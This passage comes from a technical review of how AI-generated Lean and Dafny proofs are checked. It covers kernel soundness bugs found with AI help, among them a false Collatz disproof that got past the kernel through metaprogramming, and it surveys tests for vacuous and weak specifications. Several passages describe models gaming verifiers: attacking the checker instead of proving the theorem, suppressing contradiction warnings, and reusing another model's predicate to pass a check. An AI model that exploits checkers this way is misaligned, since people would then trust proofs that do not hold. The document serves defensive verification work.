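These bugs are programming mistakes, and whether Lean's rules are consistent is a separate question. Work by Werner and Carneiro shows that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC, the standard set theory, is consistent with the assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinities so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) adds that the two systems prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers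 and sets of them. Set theorists have worked with much stronger assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction, so errors are more likely in the programs than in the logic.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of the independent kernel nanoda accepted it.

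On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier tested lean-zip, reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), and released a corrected version the same day.

The bug concerned nested inductive types. In Lean, one defines a datatype by listing the ways to build its values, and a datatype can appear inside another one:

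```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

Here a tree is a node that holds a list of trees. To handle this, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, roughly a special version of `List` for trees. Some datatypes have a phantom parameter, which none of their values use. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type for one of these, it dropped the phantom parameter and never checked the expression in that position. A file could therefore contain a meaningless expression there and a proof of `False` that relied on it.

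Lean's front end, which translates source text for the kernel, does check that expression and would have rejected it. The file got around this with metaprogramming, which is Lean code that constructs definitions and proofs, and sent the declaration straight to the kernel. Comparator was no protection by itself because it replays the proof through the same kernel, as Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges. (The Lean FRO is the organisation that develops Lean.)

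nanoda did check the phantom parameter, but it had a different bug. An expression that takes a field out of a structure also names the structure's type, and nanoda did not confirm that the name was right. The Collatz proof placed exactly this kind of expression where the official kernel never looked. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the current version no longer had it, so anyone who had updated nanoda that week would have seen the proof fail.

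Oddly, the proof used a nanoda bug that had only just become public. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggests that both bugs surfaced that month because models had become strong enough to find them.

### More bugs in August

Brossard quotes de Moura's reaction, "This is going to keep happening," and more bugs did turn up. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and later with OpenAI's internal models. The table lists the soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed that summer, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1*, *Lean 4.33.0* and *Lean 4.33.1* (all 2026) and de Moura's postmortem. "Survives export" means that the false proof still works when a tool such as Comparator writes it to a plain file and replays it.

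| What went wrong | First fixed in | Found by | Survives export? | Does nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel allowed undefined variables in some definitions | 4.32.1 (22 July) | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Not stated |
| The kernel did not check phantom parameters | 4.32.2 (28 July) | Kumar, with AI assistance | Yes | Yes, if up to date |
| The kernel failed to recognise some types as propositions | 4.33.0 (10 August) | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
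| A fault in the system that divides code into modules | 4.33.0 | OpenAI | No | Yes |
| A file could use names that the kernel needs for nested types | 4.33.0 | OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Answers about equality depended on earlier questions | 4.33.1 (21 August) | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| A proof could yield data | 4.33.1 | OpenAI | Yes | No |
| A counter in Lean's runtime overflowed | 4.33.1 | OpenAI | Not stated | Yes |

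OpenAI also found three mistakes, fixed in 4.33.0, that may not have allowed false proofs. Anyone who used Comparator without nanoda that July was exposed to at least four of the bugs in the table.

The equality bug arose from a small optimization. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by computing with them. Its test never treats different expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to confirm that equal ones are. For example, it might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so after confirming the first two equalities it would also confirm the third. Each result was correct, but the third now depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made.

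This mattered because the kernel generates an induction principle for each datatype and then, in a separate pass, a rule for computing with it. In the false proof, the kernel recognised one part of a datatype as recursive in the first pass but not in the second. The principle therefore required four arguments but the rule supplied only three, and this mismatch made it possible to prove `False`. The fix was to store only the exact pairs already compared. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits of this bug, and nanoda rejected both.

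nanoda did accept the false proof that extracted data from a proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. If a proof could contain a number that one can take out again, two equal proofs could yield 0 and 1, and then 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore has to know whether a type is a proposition before it lets anyone extract something. When it could not work this out, it answered "no" and skipped the safeguard. It now rejects the expression. The developers had to make the correction twice, because another part of the kernel contained its own copy of the old test.

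The counter bug was in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object to determine when to free its memory. With at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make a 32-bit counter overflow, and the kernel would then use memory it had already released. Version 4.33.1 also requires a newer release of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older releases could give wrong results in rare cases.

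Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that only deliberately constructed input can trigger the three bugs fixed in 4.33.1. The bugs are a danger to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but pose little risk to people who compile their own work.

Proof assistants other than Lean have also had such bugs. In March 2026 Tristan Stérin reported, in *In search of falsehood*, seven bugs in Rocq's kernel found with Claude Opus 4.6. People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

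### What a second kernel adds

A second kernel protects against a false proof as long as the proof depends on a mistake that only the first kernel makes. Judging by August's record, this is often the case. In the tests described in the release notes, nanoda rejected every entry it was given from the table except the proof that extracted data, though an older version of nanoda also accepted the Collatz proof.

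The Collatz exception required combining two unrelated bugs in a single expression, which is hard, and updating either program would have prevented it. In the other exception, both kernels had the same bug, so an attacker needed only that one.

Two kernels are likely to share mistakes when the author of one learned the rules from the other. The clearest case is lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean. Its treatment of inductive types was copied from the official kernel, so it also had the Collatz bug. Kernels can also share underlying software. A bug in Lean's runtime may affect both the official kernel and any other kernel that runs on it, whereas nanoda, which is written in Rust, was not exposed to the counter bug. Checking a proof with more kernels also does not reveal whether the theorem is the wrong one.

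The Lean Kernel Arena, a website run by the Lean FRO, lets people compare kernels. Anyone can submit a kernel, and the site runs each one on a collection of exported proofs, some valid and some invalid. Lean FRO (2026) explained in a June talk that when two independent kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The collection includes a test for the equality bug. Of the 18 entries on the results page, Lean FRO's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, 12 correctly reject the false proof, two reach no verdict, and four accept it. One of those four is an old version of the official kernel, kept for comparison, and another is named "parse-only" and presumably does no checking. The other two, rpylean and nyaya, are separate kernels, but using either for a second check would not have caught this false proof.

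The number of kernels overstates the protection, since several appear from their names, such as "still-nanoda", to be modified copies of nanoda. A newer Rust kernel, kiota, is described as not being a modified copy. According to Lean FRO's *Checker "kiota"*, it gave the right answer in 242 tests, declined to answer in five, and was never wrong. It took 37 minutes to check Mathlib. The test results are good evidence against known bugs but weaker evidence against new ones, because the site adds tests for bugs after somebody has found them.

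### Proving the checker correct

One can also prove that a kernel has no soundness bugs. Carneiro's lean4lean project aims to do this by writing down Lean's logic in Lean and proving that the kernel follows it. When the Collatz bug appeared, the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, which is where the bug was. De Moura says completing the proof would have revealed the bug. That seems right, since nobody can prove a false statement about the code without another bug.

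*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reported in October that Claude had already written another kernel, con-leche, and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem states that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, they have an interpretation in set theory in which every theorem is true. `False` can't be true under any interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it, provided that the set theory is consistent. The proof does not slow con-leche down, and the kernel checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

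Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a kernel bug could in principle undermine it. This is unlikely, because the known bugs need inputs built to trigger them, and kiota also accepts the Arena's con-leche test, which appears to be the same development. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is a more practical concern, because the proof doesn't cover either one, as with lean-zip.

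Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and then prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. An invalid proof could pass both programs only by exploiting faults in Lean's compiled code and in Rust's.

From version 4.35, Lean includes the external kernels nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check --paranoid` exports a project in a sandbox and runs it through all four and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. De Moura describes the command as a recheck of proofs, so the user still needs something like Comparator to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. He also mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that external kernels cannot yet handle developments of that size.

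### Many kernels or a smaller one

De Moura argued for independent checking in March, in *Who Watches the Provers?*, and sees the Collatz case as support for it because the proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, drew the opposite lesson from the case. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

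Paulson defends an alternative that goes back to Robin Milner in the 1970s. The system makes "theorem" a protected type whose values can only be created by applying the basic rules of inference, so it does not need to store proofs. Paulson also objects that systems that do store proofs tend to build far too many features into the kernel, while other systems derive them from a few simple rules. The Collatz bug was in one of these built-in features.

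Paulson wrote this on 30 July, and nanoda's results on the OpenAI bugs weaken his first argument but don't entirely refute it. OpenAI's models had already found the bugs, so the results show that nanoda would have stopped those proofs, not that it had ever exposed an unknown bug. But without stored proofs, nobody could have run nanoda on them. The objection to large kernels seems stronger, and Lean's developers are acting on a similar concern. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the official kernel and working on simpler ones.

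Some critics say that proof assistants were never built to withstand attackers. Their designers wanted to protect honest users from mistakes. Lean, for example, lets a file redefine its own syntax and run arbitrary code while it compiles. Brossard adds that the Lean project had no published security policy and had not enabled private vulnerability reporting on GitHub. After the Collatz case, some people proposed restricting metaprogramming. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could still write compiled files directly or alter memory, and the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from.

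De Moura is right that a kernel can't depend on such a restriction, but it is an easy extra precaution for someone reviewing one generated program. The Collatz proof and exploits of the first six mistakes that OpenAI found all require metaprogramming, and there is no obvious reason for a proof about sorting to send declarations directly to the kernel.

### Would a model find such a bug by itself?

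People found these kernel bugs by deliberately looking for them, either themselves or with models they directed. Lean's release notes attribute the August finds to adversarial testing. No kernel soundness bug is publicly known to have first turned up while a model was being trained on whether Lean accepted its proofs, although it is unclear whether any of OpenAI's finds began that way. DeepSeek's faulty proofs probably did earn rewards in training, but they relied on a bug that suppressed an error message, and the proofs never reached the kernel.

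The difference affects how likely such a proof is to appear in ordinary use. As with Hanson's malformed number, a model would be unlikely to find the Collatz exploit by chance, because it needed several unusual pieces to fit together exactly, and a half-finished version earns no reward. A capable model might instead work out that attacking the checker is easier than proving the theorem. The deliberate searches show that current models have the skill to carry out such an attack.

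Two specialists in formal methods have bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will post a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that fools experts. The proof must be of an apparently significant result, pass Comparator, and be examined by at least two experienced Lean programmers without anyone finding the flaw for 48 hours or more. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Both sides expect more soundness bugs and expect models to cheat.

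The person betting that it will happen points out that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean proofs, and that this training keeps producing models that cheat. Experience in computer security is also a reason not to assume that anyone has found all the holes.

The other, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, thinks that an exploit can get past the kernel but will look strange under other kinds of inspection. For example, writing out the Collatz proof's malformed datatype as ordinary source code and compiling it immediately produces an error. Investigators can automate that test for every definition in a project, and they can work from the exported file, which contains no code that could interfere with them.

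The second argument is convincing for a short proof. It is less convincing for one as long as Alpöge's original 17 million lines, where a suspicious definition is easy to miss unless an automated test happens to check for the right thing. The argument also offers little protection against a subtly wrong statement, as the person making it admits.

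## Testing for contradictory assumptions

A candidate can pass every check described so far and still be vacuous if its assumptions can never all hold. The statement may be the one the user wrote, the proof may contain no escape hatch, and several correct kernels may accept it, but the result covers no cases. People write contradictory assumptions by accident, and a model can then complete the proof without changing the task.

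### Why a contradiction proves everything

As the first section explained, Dafny has to prove P ⟹ wp(s, Q) for a routine with precondition P, body s and postcondition Q, and it gives Z3 the negation:

P ∧ ¬wp(s, Q)

Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" if the body s establishes the postcondition Q from every state that satisfies the precondition P. It also returns "unsatisfiable" if no state satisfies P, whatever s and Q are, and by default Dafny's output is the same in both cases.

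Suppose a user wants to sort non-empty arrays whose elements are all different:

```
predicate Distinct(a: array<int>)
  reads a
{ forall i, j :: 0 <= i < a.Length && 0 <= j < a.Length
    ==> a[i] != a[j] }

method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  requires a.Length > 0
  requires Distinct(a)
  ensures Sorted(a)
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == old(multiset(a[..]))
{ }
```

`Distinct` should apply only when `i` and `j` are different, but the user omitted that condition. When both are 0, it requires `a[0] != a[0]`, which is always false. Only an empty array can meet the precondition, so the empty body passes verification.

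Axioms can cause the same problem even if each one is harmless alone. Suppose `Swaps(s)` stands for the number of swaps needed to sort a sequence, and the file describes it with two unproved lemmas:

```
ghost function {:axiom} Swaps(s: seq<int>): int

lemma {:axiom} AtLeastOne(s: seq<int>)
  ensures Swaps(s) >= 1

lemma {:axiom} NoneForEmpty()
  ensures Swaps([]) == 0
```

A function that always returns 1 satisfies `AtLeastOne`, and one that always returns 0 satisfies `NoneForEmpty`, so a reviewer who considers the axioms one at a time might approve both. But no function satisfies both, because `Swaps([])` would have to be 0 and at least 1. If the body of `Sort` is `AtLeastOne([]); NoneForEmpty();`, Dafny can derive a contradiction and accepts any postcondition.

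In Lean, a theorem's hypotheses can also be contradictory, and the axiom listing doesn't show this. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that turned an unproved premise into an explicit hypothesis of its theorem. The project's automatic axiom audit could not detect such hypotheses, so the project had to rely on other checks and on mathematical review.

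Contradictory requirements on the program itself, unlike contradictory assumptions, make an honest proof impossible, because no program can meet them. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 43 multi-file Lean projects, lets models report such a conflict by submitting a machine-checked proof that each specification in a group is satisfiable but no implementation satisfies them all. These requirements become dangerous when other code relies on them without proof, because they then act as contradictory assumptions.

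### Asking for a proof of false

The most direct test is to keep the assumptions and try to prove `false` instead of the guarantee. In Dafny, one can put `assert false;` at the start of the method's body. In Lean, one states a theorem with the same hypotheses and the conclusion `False`. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory.

*DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) used this test to clean its training data, which a model had translated from ordinary mathematical language. One translation assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1. The prover tried to derive `False` from each statement's hypotheses, and the developers discarded the statement whenever the prover succeeded. After this test and a separate filter for poor quality, 712,073 statements remained.

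*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) presents a set of automatic tools for Lean benchmarks that includes a similar check. The paper describes a problem about the smallest period N of a sequence. An early Lean version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and every sequence has period 0 under the definition, since shifting it by 0 places leaves it unchanged. Nothing could satisfy the hypotheses, so a trivial proof by contradiction solved the problem.

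Failing to prove `false` is much weaker evidence. Even for the faulty `Distinct`, `assert false` may fail at first. Z3 often chooses which cases of a "for all" statement to try by looking for matching expressions in the problem, and `assert false` contains no array elements. Reading `a[0]` on the line before may make the assertion succeed.

Other contradictions are harder to find. Suppose the precondition requires a non-empty array in which every element is smaller than some other element. No such array exists, because no element is larger than the largest one. But proving that every non-empty finite array has a largest element takes induction, which Z3 does not normally attempt by itself. A model could supply that argument as a lemma and complete a vacuous proof, even though `assert false` had failed to verify without the lemma.

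*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by reusing the candidate's proof. Its checker replaces the theorem's conclusion with `VacQ`, a proposition about which nothing is assumed, and recompiles the proof. If the proof still compiles, it does not depend on the original conclusion, most likely because it derives a contradiction from the hypotheses.

They developed the test after a mistake in their own library, which translates a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry concerns the Fresnel integral, a function of complex numbers that has infinitely many zeros with positive real and imaginary parts. The reference work lists these zeros in order of absolute value. The Lean theorem instead assumed a complete list in which the real parts keep increasing, so the first zero on the list would need to have the smallest real part.

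The zeros have no smallest real part. Further along the list, their imaginary parts approach 0, and a symmetry of the function maps each zero to another with the real and imaginary parts exchanged, so some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. Only the vacuity check detected the contradiction. All the language-model judges in the comparison accepted the translation, and Lean accepted the proof.

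The `VacQ` test needs a finished proof and can miss a vacuous one. For example, if a proof begins with a tactic that simplifies the original conclusion, that tactic may fail on `VacQ` even though the rest of the proof uses only a contradiction.

### Finding an input that satisfies the assumptions

An example that meets all the assumptions does establish that they are consistent. For `Sort`, one can write a caller:

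```
method Example() {
  var a := new int[3];
  a[0], a[1], a[2] := 3, 1, 2;
  Sort(a);
}
```

Dafny must prove the precondition before the call, and it can't with the faulty `Distinct`. Once the user adds `i != j` to the definition, the call should verify, perhaps with a hint or two. The caller must not use any doubtful axioms, since a contradiction in them would let Dafny prove the precondition even with the faulty definition.

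The example should be typical. If the user had left out `requires a.Length > 0`, the empty array would satisfy even the faulty `Distinct`, because it has no elements to compare. The precondition would then be consistent, but the empty body would still pass because the proof would cover only the empty array, which needs no sorting. An array of several elements in the wrong order is a much better test.

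For axioms, the example must define every symbol they describe. To test the two lemmas about `Swaps`, one can define it as the number of pairs in the wrong order and try to prove both lemmas. `NoneForEmpty` holds but `AtLeastOne` fails, so `AtLeastOne` is the one to correct. If both proofs had succeeded, the proved lemmas could have replaced the axioms.

A theorem can be worthwhile even when nobody knows an example that satisfies its hypotheses. *Kernel-Checked Exclusions for the Erdős-Selfridge Odd Covering Problem* (2026) concerns covering systems, which are finite collections of arithmetic progressions that together contain every whole number. Mathematicians don't know whether a covering system can exist in which the step sizes are all odd, different and greater than 1. The Lean proof shows that the least common multiple of the steps in such a system would have to exceed 10,000. Since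 no such system is known, the project tests its supporting lemmas on a known covering system that repeats every 12 numbers and has some even steps. This system satisfies all the hypotheses of the tested lemmas, so those lemmas are not vacuous.

An example does not establish that the contract is strong enough, which the next section covers.

### Submitting an empty proof

A quick test is to submit the task without a proof and see whether the verifier accepts it. Strelbytska and colleagues did this for their translations from TLA+ to Verus. A usable task should produce exactly one error, for the missing proof. If a task produces no errors, they count it as trivial or vacuous and discard it.

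| Translation method | Translations counted | Trivial or vacuous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed translation rules | 6,070 | 145 | 2.4% |
| Language model | 13,608 | 1,235 | 9.1% |

The two rows cover different selections of specification-property pairs, so the shares don't show that the language model translates less carefully than the rule-based program. Both methods started from the same 16,459 pairs, but the rule-based program could not translate 10,389 of them, and the language model's total leaves out 2,851 that it judged unprovable.

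The test also doesn't distinguish a contradiction from an easy theorem. Many of the competition problems mentioned earlier passed in Dafny with an empty proof, often because its solver is good at arithmetic. Mei and Douglas ran a similar test on two collections of Lean theorems, flagging any that a standard one-line proof could settle. Of the 27 flagged theorems, the collections already labelled 13 as incorrect. Expert review found one further mistake, and the other 13 were false alarms. An empty proof that passes is a good reason to reread the assumptions, but not to reject the result outright.

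### Checking which facts the solver used

When Z3 finds that a formula is unsatisfiable, it can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formula's parts that contradict each other. In a normal proof, the core includes the negated goal. If the core contains only assumptions, those assumptions contradict each other regardless of the goal.

Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, use cores to find out which statements a Dafny proof depends on. They attach a separate true-or-false variable v to each assertion and assumption, which changes the rules for weakest preconditions to:

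wp(assert A, Q) = (v ∧ A) ∧ Q

wp(assume A, Q) = (v ⟹ A) ⟹ Q

They then assert in Z3 that every v is true, which restores the ordinary rules, and check which of these assertions appear in the core.

If the core does not include the fact that v is true for some assertion, Z3 would have found no counterexample even with v false. Since a false v makes the assertion fail in every state that reaches it, no state can reach it. Either the assertion is in dead code, or the assumptions before it contradict each other. If the core does not include v for an assumption, the proof did not need that assumption, because setting v to false removes A from the proof.

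This check can find contradictions that a single example would miss. Tomb and Joshi describe a function `Find`, with a contract but no body, that returns a position strictly between two given positions. The contract can be satisfied for positions 0 and 2, but not for 0 and 1, because no whole number lies between them. Their program calls `Find` with 0 and 1, and Dafny then "proves" that an element of the sequence 42, 43 equals 45.

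Dafny's `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` option, announced for version 4.4 (Dafny, 2023), makes the verifier warn when it proves an assertion using contradictory assumptions. The option is off by default. Programmers who intend a proof by contradiction can silence the warning by marking the assertion with the `{:contradiction}` attribute. A model could also add this attribute, so a harness should check the candidate code for it.

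Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on four Dafny codebases with about 22,800 proof goals in total. It produced 707 warnings. About three quarters concerned redundant assumptions or assertions, which are untidy but do no harm. Their classification of the rest, added up over the four codebases, is:

| Cause of the warning | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms | 69 |
| Specification or proof code for impossible cases | 40 |
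| Intentional proof by contradiction | 31 |
| `assume false` in the source | 17 |
| Runtime test of something already proved | 9 |
| Dead program code | 2 |

The 69 warnings in the first row came from a single mistake. Dafny adds its own axioms to describe how memory works, and in one of the projects those about newly created objects contradicted each other. The developers have since fixed the axioms. Reading the project's source would not have revealed the contradiction, because the axioms were not in it.

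The analysis increased the average time per query by 20% to 73%, depending on the project. The median changed by only −4% to 6%, so a few difficult queries account for most of the increase. The analysis also caused some valid proofs to fail, raising the number of failures from 6 to 28. It is therefore better to run the analysis separately and use the ordinary run to decide whether the candidate verifies.

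An older method, called smoke testing, inserts `assert false` at many points in the program. On the one project where Tomb and Joshi could compare the two methods, smoke testing took about 30% longer than the newer analysis and gave 2,897 warnings instead of 78, too many to read. But the newer analysis can miss contradictions, because Z3 does not guarantee the smallest possible core and may include the goal even when the assumptions alone are contradictory.

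### A protocol that never elects a leader

Vacuity checking comes from model checking, in which a tool examines the states a system can reach. A typical property is that every request is eventually granted, but a system also satisfies this if no request is ever made. To detect this, the tool can replace "is eventually granted" with "false" and check again. The new property holds only if no request is ever made, so if it passes, the original passed vacuously.

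Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuous result as a problem. For example, a system may have no requests in the configuration under test. But a vacuous result can hide a serious fault, as it did in one of the specifications that Strelbytska and colleagues translated.

This is the leader-election protocol from an earlier section, where a model first declared a property false and then proved it. The protocol is similar to Raft, which keeps data consistent across a group of computers, or nodes. The property, Agreement, is that no two nodes are leaders in the same numbered term.

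In TLA+, a step is described by what must be true afterwards, and `messages'` stands for the set of messages after the step. To start an election, a node has to contact all the others. In a cluster of nodes a, b and c, the specification gives node a two requirements:

messages' = messages ∪ {message to b}

messages' = messages ∪ {message to c}

The two lines were presumably meant to add both messages. But each line describes the whole new set, and no set can satisfy both from the initial state. This is not an error in TLA+. The step never happens, so a cluster of three or more nodes can never leave its initial state.

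A two-node cluster can take this step because there is only one message to send. It gets stuck later, at the only step that turns a node into a candidate for leader. That step has to add a request for votes and remove the reply it has just handled, but each requirement again describes the whole new set of messages, so both can't be true. As a result, no node ever becomes a candidate or leader in any cluster with more than one node.

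The proving model did not account for this at first and gave a supposed run with two leaders as a disproof. The run relied on the code that handles one type of message, which erases the record of a node's vote and so lets the node vote twice in the same term. The reviewing model rejected the disproof because the two conflicting requirements rule out the run's first step. The proving model's eventual proof uses the invariant that any candidate or leader is the only node in its cluster, so two leaders must be the same node.

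Most of the tests in this section would probably have missed the problem. The assumptions as a whole are consistent, because TLA+ allows a system to do nothing, and a cluster that stays in its initial state forever satisfies them. Nobody could derive `false` from them, and a search for an example that satisfies them could return the idle cluster, which is no more useful than the empty array. Trying an empty proof would presumably not have exposed the problem either, since the real proof needed an invariant. A better test is to ask for a run in which a cluster of three nodes elects a leader. The specification even included the property that some node eventually becomes leader, which is false for every run of a cluster that size.

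Strelbytska and colleagues say that the same mistake with message sets recurs in their collection. Some vacuous translations are therefore probably missing from the 145 and 1,235 that passed with an empty proof.

The double vote that the prover found is also a real fault, and Raft does not allow it. It is harmless in this specification only because no election gets that far. If someone corrected only the message sets, two nodes might well be able to become leaders in the same term, which would make Agreement false.

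## Testing whether the postcondition rules out wrong programs

Even when real inputs satisfy every assumption, the contract may promise too little. Without its multiset line, for example, the sorting contract allows the method from the first section that fills the array with zeros:

```
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures Sorted(a)
{
  forall i | 0 <= i < a.Length { a[i] := 0; }
}
```

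Dafny should accept this method, but anyone who calls it loses their data. Its specification is trivial, meaning that wrong programs also satisfy it.

### Common forms of weak postcondition

Most of the examples in the table below come from *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) and *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026).

| Weakness | Example | A wrong program that satisfies it |
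|---|---|---|
| Always true | `ensures true`, or no `ensures` line | Any program |
| Only bounds the result | A binary search returns a position from −1 up to the end of the array | Always return −1 |
| Works in one direction only | Every element of the result occurs in both input arrays | Return an empty list |
| Leaves out a condition | The sorted array is in order | Fill the array with zeros |
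| Repeats the code | The result equals 2ⁿ⁻¹, because that is what the code computes | The code itself, if the formula is wrong |

Missing postconditions are easy to spot, but common. For *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected 14,936 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had accepted. Language models had written about 95% of them, for existing code, and older tools had written the rest. Overall, 22.7% had no postcondition. The prompt made a large difference. With two of the three sets of prompts, about a third of the models' accepted specifications had no postcondition, compared with only 2.6% with the other set.

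One-way conditions are harder to spot. In Lahiri's main example, GPT-4 specified a method that returns the elements two arrays share. The contract requires that the result contain no repeats and that if x is in the result, x is in both arrays. It doesn't require the converse, so the method may leave shared elements out. Human reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". Replacing `==>` with `<==>` corrects it.

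A postcondition that repeats the code can look thorough, but it also repeats the code's mistakes. The program can also copy from the specification. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one model writes eligibility rules as a Dafny predicate and another writes a method that applies them. The method can satisfy its postcondition by calling the first model's predicate, so a separate audit searches for such calls and removes those cases from the main result.

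### Trying a useless program

The easiest test is to keep the contract, replace the body with something useless and run the verifier again. If the verifier accepts the new body, the contract is definitely too weak, because a useless program has been proved to meet it.

Several wrong bodies are worth trying, because one may expose a weak contract that another misses. Filling the array with zeros exposes the contract that requires only `Sorted(a)`, but an empty body fails verification because it leaves unsorted arrays unsorted. If the contract had kept only the multiset condition, the empty body would expose it instead. For methods that return a value, good wrong bodies to try return a constant, an empty list or one of the inputs. Returning an empty list exposes the specification of shared elements that the reviewers had approved.

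A model can also look for a useless program that satisfies the specification. Zeng and colleagues prompt one to think of the smallest implementation that does so and then describe the problem it solves. One of their tasks is to check a visitor's route through a museum and return one of four answers, such as "VALID" or "MISSING_CHECKPOINT". Claude's specification required only that the result be one of the four, and the model described a program that approves every route. A reviewer can put such a program into the file and use Dafny to confirm that it meets the specification.

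A contract can be too weak even if no obviously useless program satisfies it. Lahiri describes a method that should return the largest difference between any two elements of an array. Its postcondition requires only that no difference exceed the result. A program that returns a constant fails because no constant is large enough for every array, but a program that returns the right answer plus one passes. A useless program may also satisfy the contract but fail to verify because nobody supplied a loop invariant that the proof needs.

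### Corrupting correct outputs

Lahiri's test uses outputs that are nearly right. It needs a few inputs with known correct outputs, and it does not run the program at all:

1. Replace the method's body with statements that fix the input to a known value and set the result to the correct output.
2. Ask Dafny to prove the postcondition. If it can't, the specification may be wrong, and the test stops there.
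3. Change the output so that it is no longer the expected one, and ask again. Now the proof should fail.
4. Repeat this for other changes and other inputs.

If T₁ is the set of corrupted outputs and T₂ contains those for which the proof fails, the score is

|T₂| / |T₁|

The second step is important because a postcondition of `false` would reject every corrupted output and otherwise get a perfect score.

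For the method that finds shared elements, suppose the arrays are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10. The correct result is 4, 5. Lahiri mentions the first three corruptions in this table, and the other two are of the kind that random insertion produces:

| Corrupted result | Contract with `==>` | Contract with `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 4 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 5 | Accepts | Rejects |
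| 4, 5, 9 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 4, 7, 5 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Score | 3/5 = 0.6 | 5/5 = 1 |

Lahiri's tool also gave the weaker contract a score of 0.6. It used three tests per problem and corrupted each test in up to five ways. The corruptions were swapping true and false, adding or subtracting a random number from 1 to 10, changing or appending a character in a string, and dropping or inserting an array element.

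The tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in its dataset. With a few exceptions, those that human reviewers had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. In at least three of the exceptions, including the shared-elements and largest-difference problems, the specification was weaker than the reviewers had thought. The tool also found mistakes in the tests, such as the cube of 5 copied as 25.

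The score can be too high because a failed proof counts as a rejection even when the solver stopped without reaching an answer. To prove that 97 is prime, for instance, the solver may have to check every smaller number separately, which it often doesn't do without being prompted. Lahiri replies that the tool tries corrupted outputs only after proving the correct one, and that the two proofs differ in a single value. This makes a false rejection less likely but still possible.

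The score can also be too low, because some tasks have several correct outputs and a corruption may turn one into another. If a task asks for the shared elements in any order, [5, 4] is as correct as [4, 5], so a contract should not lose marks for accepting both.

The choice of corruptions matters even more. A contract that requires only `Sorted(a)` rejects every corrupted output if each corruption swaps two different elements, but accepts them all if each corruption increases the last element. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) gives a real case in which an earlier mutation method accepted a specification for picking the odd numbers out of a list, though it did not require the numbers to stay in their original order. To get more informative corruptions, the system in *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose wrong outputs, such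 as results that are off by one.

### Corrupting the program instead

Another way to get realistic wrong outputs is to put bugs into a working program. The benchmark *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) does this with small edits, such as a changed condition, and keeps only the faulty versions that fail the program's original tests. A good postcondition should fail when one of these versions runs.

Some tools verify the faulty versions instead of running them, which makes the score harder to interpret. Misu and colleagues tried one such measure on a method that swaps upper and lower case. A model's specification for it covered only lowercase input, and even there it accepted any capital letter as the result. The measure used 33 faulty versions:

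| Specification | Share of faulty versions that fail verification |
|---|---|
| `ensures true` | 0.09 |
| The model's specification | 0.36 |
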